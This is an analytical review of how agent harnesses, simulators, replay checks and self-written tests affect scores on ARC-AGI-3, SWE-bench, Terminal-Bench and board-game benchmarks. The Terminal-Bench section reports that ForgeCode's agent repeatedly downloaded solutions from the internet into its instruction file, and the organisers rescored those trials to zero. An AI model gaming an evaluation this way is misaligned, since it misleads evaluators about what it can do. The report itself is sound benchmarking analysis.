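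Besides the 99.2% with Claude Fable 5, Zeng and colleagues have published public-set scores of 98.98% and 95.35% for Schema. For these two scores, they reran weak games and kept the better result, which raises the average even when the agent hasn't improved. For example, an agent with an even chance of scoring 50% or 100% on a game averages 75% on a single run. If the developers rerun the game once whenever it scores 50% and keep the better result, the average rises to 87.5%.

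The Fable 5 result also can't be compared with an official score, because ARC Prize's *Results* page lists none for that model on ARC-AGI-3. Schema's high scores show what the model and harness can do together on these games, but measuring the harness effect requires tests in which the same team runs the same model with and without parts of Schema.

Karten's *Continual Harness* used a cleaner design, running the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in two harnesses on all 25 public games. But it ran each harness only once, so a lucky or unlucky attempt can noticeably shift the average. With 25 games, a swing from 0% to 100% on one game moves the average by four points.

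ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure how efficiently a player learns a game it has never seen, but some perfect scores come from "warm" runs, in which the agent can reuse what earlier playthroughs taught it. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5.6 completed all 183 levels in such a run. Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42% after learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. This is a useful demonstration that one model can pass knowledge to another, but in the official harness Gemini would have had to discover the rules itself.

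The most widely reported comparison in September set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the first score came from the Provider Adapter harness and the second from the official one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed this out and admitted that TNW's earlier coverage had made the same mistake. On the official harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

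TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction. In the Standard harness, Astra still scored about 55 points more than Sol and twice as much as Opus 5. The change of model therefore accounts for most of the difference between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 99.9%, and the change of harness accounts for the remaining 37 points. The split could be different if the change of harness were counted first, but nobody has published a score for Sol on the semi-private games in the Provider Adapter harness. If Sol had scored 50% there, for example, the change of harness would account for about 42 points.

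### Which set of games is harder?

Many of these comparisons are between a public score and a semi-private one, so it matters which set of games is harder. ARC Prize's April report says the private games are harder, but its November testing policy says the public ones are.

The mid-year scores support the first answer. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public set and 1.4% on the semi-private set, and ARC Prize attributed the difference to the public games' easier design. In July, Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set in the official harness. But both models scored so low that these results mostly reflect how many early levels they could finish, and they are little evidence of how the sets compare for a model that finishes nearly everything.

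Both answers could be right, for different models. The public set could have easier opening levels, which would raise weak models' scores, and a few very hard games, which would lower strong models' scores. It also has fewer games, so failing one completely lowers a strong model's score by four points, compared with less than two on the semi-private set. This explanation is only a guess, and outsiders can't check it because, according to Stanford's entry on *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize publishes game-by-game results for the public set but only overall scores for the others.

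When ARC Prize verifies an outside submission, it accepts a difference of up to 15 percentage points between the public and semi-private sets as good agreement, which suggests a rough margin of error. A smaller gap between two harnesses therefore means little if their scores come from different sets. AVO would still be about 55 points ahead even if Opus 5 had scored 15 points higher on the public games than on the semi-private ones. Some of that lead could come from the different effort level, but Astra's results suggest that memory could account for a large part of it.

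### Verified results of later models

Several newer models have scored close to the maximum. ARC Prize listed GPT-6.1 Sol at 96.37% in September and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October. In November it added Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100.00%.

The list does not label the harness behind each score. Its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches Astra's result in the Provider Adapter harness, not its 62.7% in the Standard one. The other recent scores may well come from the Provider Adapter harness too. If so, anyone who compares GPT-5.6's 7.78% in July with GPT-6's 99.95% in September repeats the mistake that TNW corrected. Without Standard scores for the newer models, the list also can't show whether the gap between the two harnesses has narrowed since Astra.

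A better harness does not give every model a high score. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44% in late September, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% nine days later. Models can also improve a great deal with almost no change in the harness. In the official harness, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored about 1.5% in June and Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. The Decoder noted that Anthropic had not explained the jump and that independent tests suggested narrower gains, so some of the improvement may be specific to games of this kind.

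Budgets also complicate comparisons between models. The testing policy limits a semi-private run to $10,000, but all twelve of Astra's runs exceeded that limit, the most expensive by almost five times. After Opus 4.8 went over the limit in June, ARC Prize announced a hard maximum on the cost of each game. A spending limit is part of the harness because it can determine when a game stops. If the per-game maximum ended some games early for the models tested over the summer, part of Astra's lead over them in the Standard harness would come from a larger budget.

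## How much of the gain comes from the simulator itself?

Requiring a model to write and maintain a simulator has not, on its own, reliably raised its ARC-AGI-3 score. In the most direct test, the requirement lowered the score in three of four settings, though by amounts that chance could explain. Adding replay checks and ready-made programs to the simulator gave the best score in every setting, 2 to 13 points above an agent that only had to keep written notes. But every agent in that test could run code, so the agents with notes could also write simulators.

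In June and July 2026, Rodionov ran an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes one component at a time to see what it contributes. He ran it because his May agent had combined a simulator, repeated simplification and replay checks, and he could not tell from its score which of them mattered.

### Four versions of one agent

All four versions use the same Codex agent, with a shell, Python, persistent files and the same program for sending moves to the game. They differ in their prompts and, in one case, in the files the agent starts with.

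- **Textual notes.** The agent has to keep a written description of how the game works. It may still run short scripts, and it can reuse them later because each game is normally one unbroken conversation.
- **Simulator.** The agent also has to maintain a program that predicts the game and code that plans with it. It can organise these programs however it likes.
- **Simplification.** The controller also prompts the agent to simplify its code whenever the agent hands back control, usually at the end of a level. It sends one such prompt at first and four in a row on later levels.
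- **Replay checks.** The simulator now has a fixed structure with template files, and the agent receives ready-made programs for replay checks. The prompt tells the agent to run them after every change, but nothing forces it to.

The last step adds the templates, the programs and the checking instructions at once, so the results don't show which of these helps. Rodionov also did not test replay checks without simplification, or notes with simplification.

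He ran each version with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at high and extra-high reasoning effort, once on each of the 25 public games, for a total of 400 playthroughs. If a technical failure permanently ended any game, he discarded all 25 games in that set and started again. Replacing only the failed game would have favoured the agent, because long, difficult games are more likely to crash.

The table gives the average RHAE in percent, with the number of unfinished levels out of 183 in brackets.

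| Model and effort | Textual notes | Simulator | Simplification | Replay checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 (85) | 33.54 (92) | 30.60 (88) | 39.16 (78) |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 (71) | 44.72 (73) | 53.10 (59) | 53.72 (45) |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 (36) | 51.16 (53) | 58.35 (34) | 65.64 (22) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 (17) | 69.70 (17) | 73.09 (14) | 74.78 (12) |

Requiring a simulator instead of textual notes changed the score by -0.62, +4.05, -7.69 and -2.81 points in the four settings, an average loss of 1.8. Rodionov suggests that GPT-5.5 put effort into the simulator that could have gone into the game. Simplification then raised the score by between 3 and 8 points in three settings but lowered it by 3 in the weakest one, where the agent may have been rewriting a model it did not yet understand.

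The version with replay checks came first every time. If all four versions were equally good, that would happen about once in 256 tries. It beat textual notes by 5.0, 13.1, 6.8 and 2.3 points, and used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens, weighted by price.

Model and effort level usually mattered more than the version of the agent. GPT-5.5 at high effort with textual notes beat every version that used GPT-5.4.

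### How much could be chance?

Results vary widely from game to game, which the averages don't show. With GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, the agent with replay checks beat the agent with notes on ten games, lost on ten and tied on five. It was 57 points ahead on bp35 and 86 points behind on r11l.

The r11l result looks like a single bad playthrough, since the same version scored 100% on that game with the weaker GPT-5.4. If that version had scored 100% again, its overall lead over textual notes would have been 6.1 points instead of 2.3.

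Rodionov has no repeat runs from which to estimate this variation, but Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) provide a rough guide. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, they ran one fixed harness ten times on the same 20 public games. The scores had a standard deviation of 3.99 points, so about two-thirds of runs would normally fall within four points of the average.

If Rodionov's agents vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 5 to 6 points. None of the four simulator effects is large compared with that. Averaging over the four settings reduces the standard deviation to just under 3 points. The average loss of 1.8 points from requiring a simulator could therefore easily be due to chance, while the average lead of 6.8 points for replay checks over notes is probably real.

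### The same test with GPT-5.6 Sol

Rodionov later compared textual notes with replay checks, using GPT-5.6 Sol in both versions. He had made the same updates to both, including an extra prompt that asks a struggling agent what it may have overlooked.

| Effort | Textual notes | Replay checks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra high | 92.34 | 98.97 |
| Max | 95.97 | 98.77 |

At max effort, the agent with notes and the agent with replay checks both completed all 183 levels. The agent with notes took 10,111 actions, 41% fewer than the human baseline. The agent with replay checks took 7,758 but used more than three times as many tokens as the agent with notes. One game, su15, accounts for 2.0 points of the 2.8-point difference between their scores.

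Rodionov concludes that for this model, at this effort, efficient completion of the public games does not depend on a required simulator, simplification or replay checks. That is correct, but the model may still have used a simulator, because the prompt for the textual version still tells the agent that real moves are costly and that simulation inside its world model is free. Rodionov has released the complete run records, so someone could count how many of these agents wrote a simulator anyway.

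His result also changes how to read Schema's main comparison. Zeng and colleagues report that Schema beat the models' ordinary coding harnesses by 34 to 41 points. GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort, for example, scored 62.3% in plain Codex and 96.7% in Schema. But Rodionov's agent with textual notes, which also runs Sol at max effort in Codex, scored 95.97%.

A set-up that doesn't require a simulator can therefore close nearly all of that gap. The gain might come from the instruction to keep a written model of the game, the prompts to analyse each failure, or a larger allowance of actions, but the two teams' set-ups differ in too many ways to tell.

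### What happens when Schema loses its program?

Zeng and colleagues' own ablation is the best evidence that the simulator matters. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games with the longest human baselines, allowing 2,000 actions per game.

| Version of Schema | RHAE (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9 |
| No replay check | 62.3 |
| No planning tools | 59.2 |
| Prose instead of a program | 58.8 |
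| No check during play | 52.4 |

Replacing the program with prose lowered the score by 14.1 points. On level 5 of CN04, where the player has to join pieces without letting them overlap, the agent with prose kept reconsidering how the pieces connect. It needed 1,219 actions, compared with 279 for the complete version, which listed the possible arrangements in code.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict Rodionov's finding that requiring a simulator did not help, because the two studies compare different things. A program can't replay or search prose, so the prose version of Schema presumably lost the checks and the planning tools along with the simulator. The closest comparison in Rodionov's study is between textual notes and replay checks, and it also favoured the simulator, by 6.8 points on average. A larger effect on ten hard games is plausible because both versions would score close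 to 100% on easy games, which leaves less room for a difference.

The version without a check during play still had a simulator, yet it scored 6.4 points less than the version with prose. When a prediction failed, it carried on with the plan, and 58% of all its actions were moves made after such a failure. So a simulator may do harm if the agent trusts it too much. This could also be why Rodionov's agents gained nothing from a simulator alone, although he did not test this explanation. His replay-check agents had a program that stops a plan at the first wrong prediction, but none of their prompts mentioned it.

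However, the order of the four reduced versions is weak evidence. If each version played each game once, Lehmann and Vahdati's figure implies a standard deviation of about 8 points for the difference between two scores on ten games. Schema was also designed around its program, so removing the program leaves the agent in a harness that wasn't designed to work without it. Rodionov, by contrast, wrote a separate prompt for his textual agent.

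A harness can also prompt a model for predictions without having it write code. *VISTA* (2026), the direct-play harness that completed every public level with Opus 5, prompts the model to keep a file of revisable notes on how the game works, state a prediction before each batch of moves, and list what changed afterwards.

### A log in place of a simulator

A good record of past play can do much of what a required simulator does, at a much lower cost. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that adds every board, action and plan to a text file. The file can exceed 320,000 lines, but the model can search it with text commands or Python rather than read it all. The model then writes a list of up to 20 moves for the harness to carry out. The prompt has no instruction to write a simulator and is about 30 lines long, compared with about 600 for Rodionov's May agent.

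With GPT-5.5 and a limit of 500 actions per game, PRO-LONG averaged 41.2% over five runs. The same coding agent without the log averaged 24.0%. Fox and colleagues also rescored Rodionov's May agent under the same limit. It reached 45.1% in its one run, but used 5.8 times as many tokens as PRO-LONG.

The results with Claude Fable 5 are similar. Counting only the better of two runs on each game, the scores were 82.1% for PRO-LONG and 84.4% for Schema. Schema used 4.2 times as many tokens. With a limit of 2,000 actions, PRO-LONG scored 94.6% in a single run that cost $1,500.

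Agents in PRO-LONG often write simulators unprompted, so these results do not show that a log makes simulators unnecessary. In the maze game m0r0, GPT-5.5 wrote functions for the game's rules, extended them on later levels and used them to search for routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs, against an average of 34.2% without the log. On s5i5, Fable 5 wrote its own replay check.

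The agent does not seem to need a simulator that it keeps in a file and maintains. Fox and colleagues tested this by deleting the agent's own files after every call, leaving only the log. The score fell only slightly, from 41.2% to 40.7%. But the log also records tool calls, so the agent may have been able to recover its old code from there.

They also gave GPT-5.5 progressively more tools for using the log:

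| Tools | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Reading files | 23.1 |
| Text search added | 27.2 |
| Python added | 38.3 |
| Writing and editing files added | 41.2 |

Python made the largest difference, 11.1 points. This is the closest published test of what code execution contributes, but it does not isolate the simulator. The agent also uses Python to extract exact positions from the log, so some of the 11.1 points may come from reading the log more accurately. Python can also write files, so the small gain from the last step probably understates how much saved notes help.

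Strands Agents reports 99.95% for Opus 5, using a harness with the same kind of log. The harness's published code starts a fresh agent each time the game needs more moves, so the agent's only memory is its files. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games, about 29 per game. Strands Agents does not say how many were simulators.

*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) compares the value of memory and of a world model more directly. With a dedicated memory system and instructions to build a world model, GPT-5.5 scored 50.2% on the public games with a two-hour limit. Replacing those instructions with more general ones about testing hypotheses lowered the score by 8.5 points, to 41.7%, while replacing the memory system with plain text files lowered it by 11.8 points, to 38.4%. Each score comes from one run per game, so chance could easily explain why memory appeared to matter more.

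### Saved routines and hand-made tools

Karten studied the agent's actions to find the source of Continual Harness's score. The harness lets the model save Python routines, called skills, and rerun them later. A separate model call, the refiner, rereads the record of play and corrects the agent's notes and skills.

Continual Harness scored 20.54% and cost $774. Hermes, a second harness running the same Gemini model, scored 8.25% and cost $5,674. Hermes completed more levels, 70 against 64, but used far more actions on them. It could also run code, and 86% of its tool calls did, but it saved almost nothing for reuse and kept rewriting similar scripts. In Continual Harness, 62% of moves came from saved skills.

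Karten credits the reuse of skills and the refiner for most of the gain. This is plausible and suggests that lasting code can help, even though requiring it did not help in Rodionov. But Karten did not test the agent with either component removed. The 62% measures only how often the agent used its skills, and without them it might have found the same moves another way. Many skills also just carry out a routine in the game rather than simulate it.

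ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) reports that Tufa Labs, whose Duck harness runs the small open model Qwen 3.6 27B, found that hand-crafted tools hurt the model and that it did better when it improvised. The team credits its gains to a better base model and to showing the model images as well as text. The third-place entry, which does not have its model write code, scored highest with all its optional components turned off.

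*When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) reports that all three winners of the second milestone prize built on the Duck. One competitor added layers to a Duck-based harness one at a time, and almost every addition left the score at or below its starting point, with differences within the normal variation between runs.

This evidence is informal, but it usefully complements studies on the public set because the competition ranks entries on hidden games. It counts more against tools that people write for the model than against simulators the model writes for itself. It also comes from small models that run offline, whereas the several ready-made programs in Rodionov's replay-check version seem to have helped even GPT-5.4 at high effort.

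### The missing experiment

All the controlled comparisons of simulators above use public games. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after those games, so the games may have been in their training data. Rodionov removed the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers and blocked web access, but a model could still recognise a game from its appearance.

Such familiarity could hide the value of a simulator, because an agent already familiar with the rules has less need to work them out in code. This problem is much smaller for GPT-5.4. Requiring a simulator raised GPT-5.4's score by 1.7 points on average and lowered GPT-5.5's by 5.3. The difference fits that explanation, but with so few runs it could also be chance.

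Developing a harness on public games can also make its benefits look larger than they are. When Lehmann and Vahdati had models revise their own harnesses using five games, the gain was 5.6 points larger on those five than on 20 games the models had not used.

The most direct test would run the same agent on held-out games without code execution, with it, and with a simulator required. Nobody appears to have published this test. Fox and colleagues varied the agent's tools, but on public games. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on held-out games, but without code execution. Astra scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which shows that a strong enough model doesn't need to run a simulator. That score also leaves almost no room for code to improve it, so the test needs a weaker model, such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

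The agent's memory would have to be the same in every condition, because a change in memory alone can change the score a lot. Lencevicius ran Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games and raised its average score from 9% to 63% by having the harness summarise old turns instead of deleting them.

Each condition would also need several runs. In Lencevicius's study, two runs of the same game in the same harness scored 58% and 18%. Given the variation Lehmann and Vahdati measured, reliably detecting a five-point difference would take about ten runs per condition on 20 games, or about four on the 55 semi-private games. Three conditions would need 12 runs on the semi-private games, and only ARC Prize can carry out those runs. Its best Astra runs in the two harnesses cost about $19,000 and $26,000, so at similar prices the experiment would cost more than $200,000.

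## Do self-written tests and planning programs change other benchmarks in the same way?

Self-written tests and planning programs don't change other benchmarks in the same way. A model plays board games such as Connect Four much better when it writes the rules as code and a search program picks the moves. Access to a Python session added 10 to 20 points to two models' scores on static puzzles. But the tests that coding agents write for themselves usually change the score by only a few points, and a weak model's tests can lower it. Coding scores vary widely between harnesses, but the harnesses differ in many ways at once, so these comparisons don't show how much the tests contribute.

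### The same model in different coding harnesses

SWE-bench Pro is harder than SWE-bench Verified, with longer tasks and more programming languages. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of its tasks in a standardised harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in SEAL, so changing the harness made about twice as much difference as switching among those models. This comparison somewhat overstates the harness's relative importance, because leading models tend to score alike.

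Terminal-Bench gives an agent a written instruction and a sandboxed computer, and grades the result with hidden tests. *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov et al., 2026) lists nine leaderboard entries for Claude Opus 4.6. The lowest score is 58.0%, in Claude Code, and the highest is 79.8%, in a harness called ForgeCode.

ForgeCode's score of 79.8% may be inflated. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update*, ForgeCode's agent several times downloaded a solution from the internet and copied it into its own instruction file. The organisers rescored those trials to zero, but it is unclear whether the 79.8% predates that correction. Without ForgeCode, the scores still range from 58.0% to 75.3%.

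The largest gaps come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many models through shared harnesses. Zhang and colleagues cite its results on a small version of SWE-bench Verified for two harnesses: SWE-agent, which specialises in software repair, and a general-purpose one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the general-purpose harness. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12% respectively, and o4-mini's two scores differed by nearly 48 points.

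A large harness effect doesn't always change how models compare. Sonnet 4.5 was 22 points ahead of GPT-5 in both harnesses. On SWE-bench Pro, by contrast, adding a single search tool reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

Some of these gaps may come from time limits. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found that an OpenAI model scored up to 29.9 points lower in Terminus 2, Terminal-Bench's own harness, than in Codex. A larger budget for each task closed the gap, so the model could do the work in Terminus 2 but needed longer.

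### Tests that coding agents write for themselves

The most direct experiment on self-written tests found no clear effect. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness that lets the model decide whether to write tests. Two models that had written few or a moderate number of tests were told to write them, and two that had written many were told to stop. Each model attempted the same 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks under the original and new instructions.

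| Model | New instruction | Tasks where the agent changed as asked | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | -3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | -49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | -32.9% |

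None of the differences in the number of tasks solved is statistically significant. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because it newly solved 27 tasks and no longer solved 27 others, which gives an idea of how much results vary between runs.

The two models that stopped writing tests may have solved fewer tasks as a result. Together they failed 113 tasks they had solved before and solved 91 they had failed before, a net loss of 22. If the instruction had no effect, a difference this large would still occur about one time in eight. The models could still run the project's existing tests and make quick checks without saving a file, so the experiment measures the value of new test files, not of testing in general.

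Many of these files hardly test anything. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 statements per task that print a value and only five that check one. The agent mostly uses the files to see what the program does, which it can often do without a test file.

Self-written tests are also weaker evidence than replay checks, which compare a simulator with the real game. A model that tests its own software repair compares the new code with its own idea of what the code should do. If it has misunderstood the problem, it can write a wrong repair and a wrong test that the repair passes.

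*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce this problem by having a separate agent write the test without seeing the repair. The harness keeps the test only if the faulty program fails it. The repairing agent can't change the test, but it gets the results and up to five chances to revise its code. The harness submits the repair as soon as it passes the test.

In one example from the web framework Django, the first repair did not handle an empty list. The separate test caught the mistake, and the agent corrected it.

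The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs. The last column shows the results when the agent received feedback from the benchmark's hidden tests instead.

| Benchmark | Repairing model | Model that wrote the tests | Without tests | With tests | With hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.5 | 85.7 | 89.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.6 | 62.3 | 73.4 |
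| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen 3.5 35B | Qwen 3.5 35B | 61.2 | 57.3 | 69.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen 3.5 35B | GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2 | 65.3 | 69.4 |

Qwen, a much smaller model, did worse with its own tests and better with GPT-5.6 Sol's, probably because most of Qwen's tests were wrong. A good test should fail on the faulty program and pass on the reference repair. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote such tests for 87.8% of tasks and Qwen for only 22.2%. Tao and colleagues then trained a copy of Qwen to write tests, and it reached 62.2%. The copy's tests raised the original Qwen's repair score from 61.2% to 64.1%.

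GPT-5.6 Sol gained 4.2 points on SWE-bench Verified with self-written tests, but the agent also got more attempts and computation, so not all of the gain is due to the tests themselves.

On SWE-bench Pro, the tests GPT-5.6 Sol wrote added only 0.7 points, while the hidden tests added 11.8. Tao and colleagues suggest that one test of one behaviour covers too little of a Pro task. A repair on Pro must make 14 failing tests pass on average, compared with three on SWE-bench Verified.

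*SWE-Doctor* (2026) fits this explanation. Its agent writes tests that reproduce several aspects of a fault and uses them to diagnose the program as it runs. The agent scored 8.0 to 8.9 points more than two simpler agents on SWE-bench Pro, but only 2.0 to 3.9 points more on SWE-bench Verified. The diagnosis may account for part of the gain. On Verified, the agent cost $0.43 per task, compared with $0.23 for mini-SWE-agent.

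*REAgent* (2026) found that only 13% of the tests a model wrote without further guidance were correct. With its own method, which gives the model more guidance, an average of between 23% and 46% were correct, and more rounds produced more correct tests. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that stronger models write fewer but more precisely targeted tests. Self-written tests should therefore become more useful as models improve, though GPT-5.2 already solved 71.8% of Chen and colleagues' tasks while almost never writing a test file.

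### A Python session for static puzzles

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. There is no game to explore, so a simulator of the environment would have nothing to predict.

A Python session can still help, because the model can write its rule as a program and run it on the example pairs. This works much like a replay check and has the same limit, because a program that gets every example right may still fail on the new grid.

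Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) reports that an agent working in a Python session raised GPT-5.2's score on the public puzzles by 10 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 20, compared with reasoning in text. With Opus 4.6, the agent scored 85.28%.

These are the developer's own figures. The agent also draws on a method called Recursive Language Models, in which a model can call other models from its code, so some of the gain may come from dividing up the work.

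Newer models already score so high on ARC-AGI-2 that such gains can only be small. In November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. ARC Prize leaves code execution off by default, so these models probably didn't have a Python session.

Solving static puzzles is also not enough to play the games well. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on the games in ARC-AGI-3.

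### Simulators and search in board games

In board games, a simulator helps the agent by identifying legal moves and by letting a search program look ahead. Results in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) partly separate these two effects.

Gemini 2.5 Pro received a game's written rules and records of five games. It wrote the rules as a program and made corrections wherever the program didn't match the records. Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many continuations and concentrates on the promising ones, then used the program to choose moves, running 1,000 simulations before each move. The opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its moves directly.

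The arena did not tell players which moves were legal, and a player who failed to make a valid move forfeited the game. The table covers the five games without hidden information, each played 200 times.

| Game | Wins for the agent with search | Of these, by forfeit |
|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 200 | 200 |
| Generalised chess | 200 | 189 |
| Connect Four | 200 | 3 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe | 182 | 0 |
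| Tic-tac-toe | 5 | 0 |

In backgammon and generalised chess, the agent won nearly all its games because the opponent failed to make a valid move, so these results provide little evidence about search. In Connect Four and generalised tic-tac-toe, the opponent almost always played legally and still lost, so the agent won by choosing better moves. There is little to gain in ordinary tic-tac-toe, because two competent players always draw.

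Just preventing illegal moves can greatly improve a model's results. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) note in *AutoHarness* that illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a chess competition. They had the model write code that prevents illegal moves and correct it using feedback from each game. The code eliminated illegal moves in 145 text games and enabled Flash to outperform the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

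Lehrach and colleagues also tested an agent that kept the simulator but did not search. They trained a small neural network to play inside the simulator and let it choose moves without looking ahead. Against the agent with search, it won 1% of backgammon games when it went first and 3% when it went second. Against Gemini in Connect Four, it won when playing one side and lost when playing the other, while the agent with search had won every game.

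This suggests that search matters a great deal, but probably overstates its effect. The network had trained only against an opponent that moved at random, so it had little practice against good play.

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, found similar results with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. A tree search using a simulator the model wrote won 29 of 30 Connect Four games against the same model playing directly. The model made no illegal moves when it played directly.

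Aguilar Martín also showed that a simulator can pass its checks and still lose games. In a small chess variant, if neither side has won after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decides about 2.5% of games between random players but about half of those between competent ones. If a rule decides a fraction r of random games and the check uses N of them, the probability that the check never meets the rule is:

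(1 − r)^N

With r at 2.5% and N at 40, this is about 36%. Aguilar Martín measured how much missing the rule hurts play, using a hand-written simulator that left it out. An agent using this simulator scored 40.4% against one with the correct rules, counting a draw as half a win. Two agents with the correct rules scored about 50% against each other.

GPT-5.4 mini then wrote 20 simulators from instructions that omitted the rule. Nine passed the check, and agents using them scored 34.5%. In further tests, the models did not work out the missing rule even with extra examples of it.

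This risk is lower for an agent in ARC-AGI-3, because it checks its simulator against its own play and can repair it during the game, whereas Lehrach and colleagues' agent finished its simulator before play began. But ARC-AGI-3 also requires the agent to discover the rules, which the board-game agents received in writing. When Aguilar Martín withheld the rules of two less familiar games, none of the simulators passed the check. The board-game results are therefore good evidence that search helps once the rules are known, but not that a model can learn the rules.

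### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A 2025 dispute was about whether a model should carry out a long procedure itself or may write a program to do it. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 10 disks take 1,023 moves and 15 take 32,767.

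In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple asked models to solve Tower of Hanoi puzzles by writing out every move without tools. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero as the number of disks grew. Supplying the algorithm in the prompt made little difference. Near the point of failure, the models also began to reason less, although they had room to reason more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning had a basic limit.

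Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the longest solutions were too long for the models to write out. When he asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote one.

Lawsen's point about length holds for 15 disks. At roughly ten tokens per move, the answer would take more than 300,000 tokens, and the limit in the Apple experiment was about 64,000. But length can't explain why models were already failing at around 10 disks, where the answer would take only about 10,000 tokens.

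In *Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (2025), Song and colleagues then gave models a Python interpreter and a scratchpad. With these tools, the reasoning models did better than ordinary language models at every level of difficulty.

The three experiments test different abilities. Writing out the moves tests whether a model can follow a procedure for hundreds of steps without a mistake. Writing the program tests whether it knows the procedure and can express it in code, although the model may remember the program because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. Giving the model an interpreter tests whether the model and its tools can solve the puzzle together.

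A model can thus fail the first experiment and still succeed in the other two. Shojaee and colleagues found a real weakness in unaided models, but it doesn't show that the models failed to understand the puzzle. A correct program also doesn't show that a model could have carried out the steps itself. In ARC-AGI-3, a model can't rely on a remembered program unless it has already seen the game.

### When a harness matters much or little

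Some carefully designed harnesses make no measurable difference. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared its own simple harnesses with Claude Code and Codex. It measured each agent's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the agent completes about half the time.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports no significant difference between harnesses for either model tested. METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat METR's ReAct harness with Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat METR's Triframe harness with GPT-5 in 14.5%.

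METR also quadrupled Claude Code's token allowance to 32 million to check whether it had run out, but the result barely changed. The two products may still have been at a disadvantage, because METR's versions were somewhat rough and both are designed for a person to check in on the work.

Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 no advantage over ReAct on METR's tasks, although the same model scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in SEAL on SWE-bench Pro. The two comparisons differ in both the tasks and the harness Claude Code was compared with. ReAct is a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. If a simple harness already gives a model the tools and time it needs, a more elaborate one may add little.

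A harness affects scores much more when it lacks something the task requires. Terminus 2 lowered an OpenAI model's score by up to 29.9 points when time was short. OpenAI found that discarding old messages lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. In the board games, Gemini had no list of legal moves when it played directly.

Zhang and colleagues expect the harness to matter most on long tasks and among models of similar ability. Long tasks give a harness more chances to lose information or mishandle an error. But Symbolica's gains came on puzzles that fit on a single page, so a harness can matter on short tasks too. A program also helps when the model can check it against known answers, such as the example pairs in ARC-AGI-2. Coding agents rarely have such answers for the behaviour they need to repair.

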